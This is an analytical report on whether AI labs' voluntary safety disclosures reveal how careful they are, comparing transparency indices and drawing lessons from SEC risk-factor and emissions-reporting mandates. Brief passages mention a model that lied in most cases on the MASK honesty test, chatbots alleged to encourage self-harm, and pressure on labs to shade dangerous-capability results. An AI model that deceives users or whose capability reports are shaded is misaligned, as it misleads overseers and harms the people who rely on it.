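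Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories. They based the scores only on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that kept a promise without writing about it got no credit. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Those companies may have weak security, or they may keep their security measures private so that thieves can't learn about them.

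The AI Safety Index is the most ambitious of the three because it is meant to grade labs' conduct as well as their disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave eight experts evidence on 35 indicators, and the experts awarded letter grades in six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. But much of the evidence came from the labs' own documents and their answers to the Institute's survey, and a lab earns credit for answering the survey.

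| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Its questions on risks and safeguards (out of 10) | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 80% | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 83% | 2.31 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 77% | 2.08 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Did not sign | 1.17 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 67% | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Did not sign | 1.02 |
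| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Did not sign | 0.98 |
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 53% | Not graded |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score above Meta in every column, but the gradings disagree about the order of those three and of the labs below them. The gradings also share most of their source material. If a lab writes thorough documents, all three groups of researchers will find them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of carefulness than agreement among three independent inspections would be.

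IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the history of the Transparency Index, but IBM is not a frontier lab. It estimates that the assessed model cost about $10 million to build, and the company has few of the secrets that frontier labs want to keep from rivals.

### Do the rankings last?

If a lab's safety reports reveal how careful it is, and that changes slowly, the same labs should stay near the top of safety rankings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third, as did the July and December 2025 editions. The labs below them moved around more. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

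The Transparency Index has nearly turned upside down. Its researchers scored six companies in both 2023 and 2025:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.66, where 1 means they match and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. Part of the negative correlation comes from changes to the questions, since the researchers kept only nine of the 100 unchanged for 2025. But some companies also told the public less. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model and none for Llama 4, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

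The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy. Refusing was a poor sign of secrecy, though, since Anthropic submitted no report in 2025 and still outscored every other frontier lab. General transparency looks like a business decision that companies revise every year or so. The ten questions on risks and safeguards are a better guide to something more lasting, such as a lab's culture.

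### Did the labs that published more take more care?

Answering this requires a measure of care that doesn't depend on a lab's own reports. The AI Safety Index has an imperfect one, its Current Harms area. Four of that area's seven indicators are test sets designed by outside researchers, which measure things like how often a model gives harmful answers. The other three cover watermarking, privacy and how well safeguards survive when users retrain a model. A separate area, Information Sharing, grades how open each lab is.

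| Lab, December 2025 | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| xAI | C | F |
| Z.ai | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | C− | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D+ |
| Meta | D− | D+ |

More open labs got somewhat better grades for harms. The rank correlation is 0.52, but two unrelated rankings of eight labs would be at least that similar about one time in ten. The relationship also depends entirely on the top three labs. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.80. xAI was the most open of those five and had the worst grade, while Meta was the least open and tied for the best. Openness helped a reader identify the leading group, but it was useless or even misleading for choosing among the rest.

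These grades also concern everyday misbehaviour. A lab can train its model to refuse rude requests and still fail to check whether the model could help someone make a virus.

Another possible measure of a lab's care is whether it keeps its promises. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made an unusually precise promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The lab argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Its next model to attract attention, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

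In this case, publishing a framework did not prove that xAI was careful. But outsiders caught the breach only because xAI had published a number they could compare with a test result. A lab that promises to "maintain appropriate safeguards" can never break its promise so visibly, so counting broken promises would reward vagueness.

Incidents are no easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Both labs rank near the top of the institute's index, but they also serve enormous numbers of people, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare harm per user across labs. The suits also concern self-harm, which reports on weapons and cyberattacks weren't written to predict.

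### Other reasons to publish

Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places in their study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed two months later, although both groups had more than a year to publish something. Size may explain some of these differences, since large companies can afford people to write policies, but it can't explain all of them. Apple came last with 13%, and Anthropic outscored Google and Microsoft, which are far bigger.

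Legal risk probably influenced what labs disclosed more than their carefulness did. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results attract customers, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. They give a similar explanation for secrecy about training data, which is the subject of copyright suits against several labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. A lab being sued over its training data has good reason not to disclose it, even if it tests thoroughly for weapons risk.

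Scores also varied with the type of customer. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks questions before it buys, while most people who use a chatbot never ask. Grossman's argument depends on buyers who ask and who treat a missing answer as a bad one.

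Labs also cite competition as a reason not to disclose. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 questions because it was proprietary. Google declined to give the computing power used in training, saying the figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". IBM and Writer, a smaller company that sells to businesses, did disclose theirs, so disclosure is possible, but it might hurt Google more. As in the model by Bertomeu and colleagues, outsiders can't tell whether disclosure would really hurt Google or whether Google is making an excuse.

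### Half a test result

Suppose a lab reports that its model correctly answered only 5% of a set of questions about making a biological weapon. The model may not know the answers, or it may know them and refuse to give them. To find out, testers have to run the same questions on a version without safeguards. If that version scores 6%, a criminal who breaks the safeguards gains almost nothing. If it scores 80%, the public's safety depends entirely on the safeguards holding. (The figures are invented.)

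Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues looked in six labs' reports for safety evaluation results from both before and after mitigations were applied, and found both at only one lab (*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025).

| Lab and model | Dangerous abilities without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported only whether the model crossed set thresholds | Not reported |
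| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (weapons) | One sentence, which didn't specify the version tested | Same |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | Not reported | Brief results on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Its separate cybersecurity tests used models supposedly "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so the true danger could have been higher than Meta measured.

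Google left out the result for Gemini 1.5 without safeguards, which would have been more likely to alarm readers. The omission mattered because customers could retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic left out the result with safeguards, which would normally look better, so a wish to hide bad news is a less natural explanation unless the safeguards performed poorly. Readers couldn't tell whether either lab had run the missing test, so a lab with a bad result could pass for a lab with none, as in Dye's model.

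Anthropic later filled this gap voluntarily. By the end of 2025 it was one of three companies, with OpenAI and IBM, that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Google did not, although when the Future of Life Institute graded seven labs that July, Google was one of only three that had reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities. Whether Google ranked among the leading labs therefore depended on which of these disclosures a reader checked.

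### Is a delay more convincing than a report?

A lab can show restraint through its actions as well as its documents. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI. They define these as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if it backs down. They distinguish four kinds:

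- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a lab builds an expensive testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with a commitment to submit to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered later. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is an example.

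Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's example from the industry is Anthropic's first Claude model. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a rush among competitors, but Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up revenue it could have earned in the meantime. They classed this as an instalment cost and saw it as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid cutting corners. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious commercial motive for praising its rival.

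The objection is that a careless lab might also delay a release, because restraint is good publicity. Suppose a delay costs any lab 2 in lost sales, and a careful lab values the slower race at 1.5 because it worries about accidents. If a reputation for restraint is worth 1, the careful lab gains 0.5 by waiting, while a careless lab would lose 1. Only the careful lab waits, so customers can tell which lab is careful. But if the reputation is worth 2.5, the careless lab also gains 0.5 by waiting, so both labs wait and customers can't tell them apart. Sam Altman raised an objection of this kind when he complained about fear-based marketing after Anthropic's 2026 warning about Mythos.

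Nobody outside Anthropic can measure what the delay cost, or how many customers and recruits the reputation has since brought in. As a young company with little computing power, Anthropic may have given up less by waiting than its current revenue suggests. The delay is still better evidence than a framework, because any lab that gives up sales loses money, while even a careless lab can write a framework in a week. CSET's brief also warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

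Anthropic's other well-known signal was a case of tying hands. Its framework committed it to pause development if it couldn't adequately safeguard a dangerous model. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the pressure he described is a serious problem for readers, because the more a lab would lose by keeping a promise, the more reason it has to shade the test results that would trigger that promise.

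Weakening its pledge did Anthropic little harm, at least with one set of graders. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the retreat and asked Anthropic to reverse it, but the company's overall score only fell from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The panel's membership had changed in the meantime, and the reviewers liked other parts of the new framework, such as its commitment to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened similar pledges, so Anthropic also lost little ground to its closest rivals. In CSET's terms, the pledge was a costly signal only if breaking it would harm Anthropic, and readers who relied on it in 2024 had overestimated that harm.

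### What a handful of labs can prove

Of the models in the earlier sections, the one in which each lab has its own private cost of disclosure fits this record best. Labs published what they could disclose with little effort or risk, or what helped sell their products, and withheld what would have helped rivals or people suing them. These costs differed between labs and between topics within the same lab, which explains why Anthropic and OpenAI could be the most forthcoming frontier labs about risks and safeguards and among the least forthcoming about the resources behind their models. Full unraveling doesn't fit, because labs stayed silent on important questions for years. A clean separating outcome doesn't fit either, because frameworks were so easy to imitate that by late 2025 having one was uninformative, and xAI broke the most precise rule in its own framework within a week.

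SB 53's requirement to publish a framework therefore destroyed almost no information that readers could have drawn from the five American labs' choices about publishing one. Its requirement to summarize risk assessments could destroy more, because before 2026 labs still differed in whether they reported serious tests, and those that did seem to have been somewhat more careful.

The evidence that voluntary reports somewhat separated careful labs from careless ones comes from very few labs. In July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the three that reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities. Among the seven labs graded that month, the same three had the best Current Harms grades in December. If reporting were unrelated to harms, a perfect match would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%. But OpenAI's C− was only one step above the D+ that Meta and DeepSeek received. If either had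 overtaken OpenAI, only two of the three would have matched, and the chance of matching at least two by luck is 37%. Even the perfect match doesn't show that careful labs chose to report. The three also had well-established safety teams, and any lab with such a team might both write better reports and train a model that behaves better.

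## What happened when companies were obliged to disclose risks

There are too few frontier labs to measure precisely what their voluntary reports revealed, but thousands of American companies have been through a similar change. Until 2005 most of them could choose whether to warn investors in their annual reports about what might go wrong with the business, and now most have to. These warnings, known as risk factors, resemble safety reports because each company describes its own dangers, mostly in words rather than numbers.

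Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 293 companies from 1996 to 2010. While disclosure was voluntary, companies likely to face a lawsuit wrote more informative warnings than companies that weren't. After the mandate, that difference mostly disappeared, as opponents of mandates would predict, but largely because the less informative warnings improved.

### From a reward to a duty

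In 1995 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over forecasts that proved wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements." A company that predicted rising sales could protect itself by explaining what might keep sales from rising. Perfunctory warnings didn't count. One court refused the protection to a company whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed, and another objected to warnings too cryptic for the average investor.

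The protection mattered little to a company that was unlikely to be sued. Nelson and Pritchard estimated each company's chance of a lawsuit from factors such as its size, share price and trading volume. The chance averaged 13% a year in the top tenth of companies and never exceeded 1.5% in the bottom six tenths. They randomly sampled 181 high-risk companies, which had been in the top tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and 112 low-risk companies, which had stayed in the bottom six tenths throughout. "High-risk" refers only to lawsuits. Even a carefully run company's share price can collapse, and shareholders often sue when that happens.

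In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, made most public companies list their most significant risks in every annual report. It asked for plain English and discouraged generic warnings, but didn't say which risks to cover. SB 53 gives labs similar freedom, since each lab writes the framework it reports on.

### Length, repetition and readability

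Nelson and Pritchard used three measures of whether a warning was meaningful. The simplest was its length in words.

To measure repetition, they split each year's text into every possible run of three consecutive words. If $A$ is the set of runs in one year's text and $B$ the set in the next year's, then

$$\text{Resemblance} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a lab writes "our model may help hackers" one year and "our model may help hackers write viruses" the next. The first sentence contains three runs of three consecutive words. The second contains the same three and two more, so the similarity score is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical texts score 1. Warnings by two different companies typically scored about 0.01, so a high score is a reliable sign of copying.

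For readability they used the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables})$$

The table gives the typical (median) company's results, with word counts converted from the logarithms that Nelson and Pritchard report.

| | Low-risk, voluntary | High-risk, voluntary | Low-risk, compulsory | High-risk, compulsory |
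|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 240 | 2,250 | 2,600 | 5,400 |
| Resemblance to previous year | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Years of schooling needed | 23.0 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 21.7 |

High-risk companies wrote about nine times as much as low-risk ones before the mandate and about twice as much after it. Some of that gap reflects differences such as size and a general tendency to write long reports. With those held constant, high-risk companies wrote 3.7 times as much before and still about twice as much after.

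The mandate almost certainly caused the low-risk companies to write more. Their typical warning never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary, then grew sharply in 2005. High-risk companies' warnings lengthened throughout the period, from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, so the mandate's effect on them is harder to judge.

*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard 2016), the published version of the study, says the two groups converged because low-risk companies improved. That is clearly true of length and readability. Low-risk companies' warnings came to require about two fewer years of schooling to understand, though still roughly as much as a doctorate. The explanation is only partly true of repetition, because on average half of that convergence came from high-risk companies copying more. Low-risk companies rewrote their warnings for 2005 and then quickly went back to copying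 as much as before.

The mandate may have had nothing to do with that extra copying by companies that had once disclosed voluntarily, though supporters of the boilerplate argument could cite it. Both groups also repeated more of the section in which managers discuss the year's results, and the risk-factor rule didn't cover that section.

### Did the warnings predict anything?

A warning can be long, fresh and readable without helping investors judge risk. Nelson and Pritchard tested whether the warnings helped, using two measures of how risky a company's shares were in the 250 trading days after its report. Beta measures how strongly a share price moves with the whole market. Volatility, as they measured it, is how much the price swings from day to day for reasons specific to the company.

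They asked whether companies with longer warnings had riskier shares the following year, after allowing for how risky the shares already were. The table shows their estimates converted into the difference associated with doubling a warning's length.

| | Beta | Daily volatility, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, voluntary | +0.030 | +0.04 |
| Low-risk, voluntary | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.07 |
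| High-risk, compulsory | +0.010 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Low-risk, compulsory | +0.011 (not significant) | +0.10 |

Before the mandate, high-risk companies' warnings were significantly more informative by both measures. Afterwards, Nelson and Pritchard found no significant difference between the groups.

The length of risk warnings had been a better guide to volatility for high-risk companies than for low-risk ones, but this difference disappeared because the low-risk companies' warnings became more informative. When disclosure was voluntary, low-risk companies that wrote more had smaller price swings the following year, so an investor who read longer warnings from them as a sign of danger would have been misled. Once disclosure was compulsory, longer warnings went with larger price swings in both groups.

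The beta results are less favourable to the mandate. Before the mandate, high-risk companies' warnings predicted beta, but afterwards neither group's did. This could be a real loss of information, but the later estimate comes from only 398 reports, compared with 1,077 earlier, and is so imprecise that the true figure could be as high as before. Nelson and Pritchard also describe a study of compulsory warnings from 2005 to 2008 (Campbell and colleagues, 2014), which found that longer warnings went with higher beta and higher volatility.

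Repetition and readability didn't predict risk in either period. A regulator that graded these warnings by how much they had changed since the previous year would have been using a plausible measure with no detectable connection to risk.

Warnings can predict risk even if nobody reads them, because a company in a hazardous business has more risks to list. Nelson and Pritchard describe two other studies that offer some evidence about whether investors respond to warnings. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences about risk in annual reports from 1994 to 2007, and found that when a company added more of them, trading in its shares increased around the filing date. Li (2006) found that companies that more often used words like "risk" and "uncertain" later had lower earnings and share returns. Investors apparently noticed the warnings but underestimated them, since prices should otherwise have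 fallen straight away instead of over the following months.

### What readers lost and what they gained

Before 2005, investors could learn something about a company's risk from whether its annual report contained any warnings. About 17% of the low-risk companies' reports contained none, compared with 3% of the high-risk companies'. Under the mandate, only one report in 619 contained none. The mandate therefore removed nearly all the information investors could get from a company's choice to stay silent. It also shrank the difference in length between the two groups' warnings, which had helped investors tell them apart.

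But here silence was a sign of lower risk. Companies that were unlikely to face a lawsuit were about five times as likely to stay silent, presumably because they had little to gain from the legal protection. This is the reverse of what Grossman's argument predicts. An investor who assumed that silent companies were hiding risks would have avoided some of the safest ones. People could make the same mistake about a lab that publishes no weapons-related tests because its models are too weak to be dangerous.

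In return, investors got usable warnings from companies that had previously written little or nothing useful, while the best companies' disclosures stayed roughly the same. On length and readability, this resembles the version of the 200-lab example in which reports improved and readers gained from the mandate.

The study can't show exactly how much of this the mandate caused, because the rule applied to nearly everyone and left no similar group of companies for comparison. The sample also shrank, from an average of 60 low-risk companies a year in the voluntary period to 37 in the compulsory one, and the companies that remained may have been better at reporting anyway. But a gradual loss of companies can't explain the sudden jump in 2005.

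Another reason for caution about applying these results to AI is that a careless lab has something to hide. The low-risk companies had little incentive to warn and not much to hide, so they may have improved their disclosures willingly once the SEC insisted. Shareholders could also sue the companies over a misleading report, while most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no contract with the lab and don't own its shares.

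### Why boilerplate survives

Boilerplate may be the safer choice for companies, even though courts say they prefer specific warnings. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu examined court decisions from 2005 to 2015 about allegedly misleading forecasts. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, they found that courts and regulators were less likely to criticise standardised warnings as inadequate. This gives lawyers a reason to copy wording that has already survived a challenge.

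Companies also have little reason to delete a warning once they have written it. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies wrote more when their chance of being sued went up, but didn't write less when it went down. Companies add a paragraph for each new concern and keep the old ones even after they are plainly out of date, like warnings about the Year 2000 computer bug in 2001.

Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, voted for the 2005 rule as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk section, which he called "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", is now one of the longest in the average annual report.

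In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten companies' risk sections by requiring a summary of any that ran to more than fifteen pages. It hoped that companies would cut the section to avoid the extra work. Some may have, but many more kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section got longer.

Atkins suggested two other remedies, depending on what the warnings are for. If they are meant to inform investors, the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that affect almost every company, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and annual reports could refer to it. If companies write them mainly as a legal defence, the SEC could protect companies that leave out widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses, which would give lawyers less reason to list every conceivable risk.

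Putting common risks in a separate list would restore some of the information that readers get from a company's choice to disclose a risk. When every report includes a hurricane warning, readers can't tell which companies are worried about hurricanes. If the list covered hurricanes, a company that still discussed them in its own report would probably have a particular reason. A list of dangers common to all frontier models could do the same for safety reports, though readers would no longer know whether a lab that referred to the list had thought about its contents.

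Krysa (2026), in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, expects courts to disagree about which events are likely to affect most companies and warns that investors could be less prepared for foreseeable disruptions. As of March 2026, both reforms were only proposals in a speech, with no formal rulemaking.

### Compulsory warnings, voluntary forecasts

A mandate can also lead companies to volunteer other information. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) compared companies that had already been disclosing risks with those that started only when the SEC made them. After 2005, the late disclosers increased the number of predictions they volunteered by more than the early ones did. A change in the economy that affected both groups alike would not explain that difference.

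The 1995 law explains the increase in forecasts. A company needs cautionary statements to protect its forecasts under that law, and the mandate made every late discloser write some. Managers who had been afraid to make forecasts could now make them more safely. The increase was larger at companies whose managers had more to gain from the protection. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work, companies that shareholders had sued in the past were especially forthcoming.

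Once companies had to publish risk factors, investors could no longer learn much from a company's decision to publish them, but they could learn something from its decision to publish a forecast. Huang and colleagues found that investors in the late disclosers became better informed, partly because of the risk factors themselves and partly because of the additional forecasts. These results are evidence against the view that mandates only destroy the information carried by a company's choice to disclose.

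However, nearly all of the increase came from positive forecasts. This could mean that companies had been holding back honest optimism for fear of lawsuits, or that they started exaggerating once it was safer. HKUST's summary mentions the worry that legal protection could be a "license to lie". The finding that investors became better informed counts against widespread lying, though it doesn't mean that every forecast was sincere.

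The result probably won't carry over to safety reports, because it depends on companies getting legal protection for optimistic claims in exchange for disclosing risks. SB 53 gives labs no such general protection for claims about their models when they publish the required risk summary. If legislators added it, labs might publish more predictions about what their next models will be able to do, but readers would have to be more skeptical of them.

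### A promise to keep reporting

A company that discloses voluntarily can stop. An investor deciding whether to hold shares for several years cares about future reports as well as the current one. A company can't easily prove that it will keep publishing when the news is bad, but a legal duty to publish makes that commitment believable.

Cheng, Liao and Zhang (2013), whose study Nelson and Pritchard summarise, tested this after the SEC exempted companies with a market value below $75 million from some disclosure requirements in 2008. They looked at liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Investors trade less readily when they fear that the other side knows something they don't. Liquidity fell most at the companies that stopped disclosing, but it also fell at those that carried on voluntarily. Cheng and colleagues read this as support for the idea that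 a mandate commits companies to disclosure in a way that voluntary disclosure may not be able to replace.

The American companies that kept disclosing after their mandate ended were in much the same position as the British companies that kept their audits after 2004, yet the British companies' credit ratings rose. When a mandate ends, readers learn that a company that still discloses is choosing to, but they lose the assurance that it will continue. The good news outweighed the lost assurance for the British companies but not for the American ones.

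The British and American results may differ because the disclosures had different readers. The British ratings came from a single agency that specialises in judging companies and could revise a rating whenever an audit stopped. Small American companies' shares trade among many investors, some of whom may not have noticed which companies had continued disclosing. The 2008 financial crisis may also have contributed, because many small companies' shares became harder to trade that year for reasons unrelated to disclosure. The crisis is less likely to explain why companies that stopped disclosing did worse than those that continued.

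Readers of safety reports also have reason to value commitment after Meta's missing Llama 4 report and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. A hospital that signs a three-year contract with a lab will depend on models the lab hasn't built yet. This year's voluntary report is little help to the hospital if the lab may stop publishing when its next model does badly. A law at least ensures that the lab will publish some report.

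The SEC may soon provide a much larger test. In May 2026 it proposed exempting all but the largest established companies from several requirements, including the requirement to disclose risk factors. The SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would qualify for the lighter rules, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The remaining companies account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in that form, arguing that Congress meant such exemptions to be a temporary stage for new companies.

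If the proposal becomes law, researchers will be able to see which companies keep publishing risk factors and how investors treat them. The results will be hard to interpret as a measure of candour. Gibson Dunn notes that many small companies that are already exempt publish risk factors anyway, in case the warnings help them in court. The exemption would also cover every newly listed company for five years, whatever its size, so a frontier lab that went public could leave risk factors out of its annual reports during those years.

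### Companies that leave

Companies can also respond to a mandate by moving somewhere it doesn't apply, which makes its effects harder to judge from the companies that remain. After the Securities Act of 1933 introduced federal disclosure rules for public share offerings, the returns on new shares varied less. Investors may have become better at judging risk, or the riskiest companies may have started raising money privately, where the rules didn't apply. In the second case, the public market would look more transparent even though nobody had learned anything about the companies that left.

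Bushee and Leuz (2005), also summarised by Nelson and Pritchard, studied a clearer case. In 1999 the SEC's disclosure requirements were extended to the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small companies' shares. Companies there that didn't already report to the SEC had to start doing so or leave the market.

| Company's situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Already subject to the requirements | Share price rose relative to the market |
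| Began reporting in order to stay | Share price fell relative to the market, on average |
| Didn't comply | Moved to the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market |

Many companies moved to the Pink Sheets. The mandate backfired for their investors, who had no more information than before and now held shares that traded in a market with weaker rules. The companies that stayed and complied lost value on average, which suggests investors thought the new reports would cost more than they were worth to those companies.

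The companies that already reported gained when other companies in their market had to report too. If reporting had been a signal that set them apart, they should have lost from the change. Bushee and Leuz's results suggest that one company's disclosure benefits others, perhaps because investors trust a market more when everyone in it has to report. The departures may also have left these companies with fewer rivals for investors' money. And because the law had already required them to report, investors could infer less from the fact that they reported than from a volunteer's decision to do so.

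Leaving was easy for a company whose shares could trade on the Pink Sheets instead. A frontier lab that gave up its customers in California or the EU to avoid a safety report would lose far more than the report costs. A smaller developer close to SB 53's thresholds could avoid reporting more cheaply by limiting its sales or the computing power it uses for training to stay below them. Readers who looked only at reports from labs above the thresholds would not see that this had happened.

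## What environmental reporting shows about measured and narrative disclosure

Environmental reporting can help show whether a mandate works better when it demands a number, which the risk warnings in annual reports can't do because they consist almost entirely of words. Some environmental laws require measured disclosure, in which a company publishes a defined quantity, such as its carbon dioxide emissions in tons. Others require narrative disclosure, in which a company describes its policies and risks in its own way. Measured mandates changed what companies did, even those that had already been publishing the number voluntarily. Under Europe's main narrative mandate, investors seem to have learned little from companies that reported only because they had to.

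### True reports that misled

Under a 1992 law, American companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a public registry at the Department of Energy. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reported cuts with the companies' actual emissions. As a group, the companies that joined reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell at companies that stayed out. Participation was therefore not a reliable sign that a company was cutting its emissions.

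Companies that reported voluntarily could look cleaner than they were without lying. *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study, explains that a company could report on its whole business or only on selected projects. It could also choose which past year to measure against, or use a hypothetical level of emissions instead. For example, a power company that cut emissions by 100,000 tons by replacing an old boiler, but added 300,000 tons by running another plant harder, could truthfully report a cut of 100,000 tons in a year when its total emissions rose by 200,000. Of the 550 reports in that version of the study, 323 came from companies whose emissions had gone up.

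A lab could do the same in a safety report by describing the one safeguard it had strengthened and leaving out the others.

Joining the registry wasn't a reliable sign of carelessness either. The volunteers tended to be large companies facing growing demand for electricity, so their emissions might have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon found that volunteers faced strong pressure from regulators, and that taking part had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output). The choice to report therefore revealed more about a company's size and political situation than about its efforts to pollute less, so a mandate would have destroyed little useful information by removing that choice.

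Pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join the registry, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that the groups saw it as greenwash.

Outside checks may be a better sign of environmental performance than participation in voluntary disclosure. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* examined companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that answered the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), an investor-backed survey about climate change. Total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management practices but hadn't had an outsider audit their figures. Companies in consumer-oriented industries took part at high rates whatever their emissions, presumably because their customers liked to see it. By one measure, though, basic transparency was associated with greater carbon efficiency.

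### When large power plants had to publish a number

In 2010 the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began requiring American facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions if they emitted at least 25,000 metric tons a year. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures on a searchable website. The program set no limit on emissions.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) tracked how much carbon dioxide 2,055 power plants emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity from 2004 to 2018. Plants in the mandatory disclosure program cut this rate by about 7% compared with plants outside it, and estimates from other versions of the analysis ranged from 4% to 10%.

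The program gave the public almost no new information about these plants. The Department of Energy had been collecting their emissions data for years, and anyone could get it, but finding and cleaning it took a lot of work. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the cuts to the data becoming more prominent and easier to compare. If they are right, a law that makes labs put their test results in one place could matter even when the labs have already published every figure.

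Shareholders may explain part of the response, since plants whose owners belonged to the S&P 500 cut their rates by 14%, compared with about 6% for the rest. Natural gas also became cheap in these years, which is another possible explanation. Coal and oil plants in the program were more likely to switch fuels than those outside it. Yang and colleagues question whether cheap gas would have made plants just above the threshold more likely to switch than those just below it. But they didn't limit their comparison to plants near the threshold, and gas prices may have affected very large plants differently from small ones.

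Many companies owned plants both inside and outside the program, and some also seem to have shifted emissions to the plants outside it. Emission rates at these companies' outside plants rose by 25% to 56%, depending on the method, relative to plants owned by companies that didn't have to report at all. When Yang and colleagues averaged emission rates across all of a company's plants, they found no significant fall.

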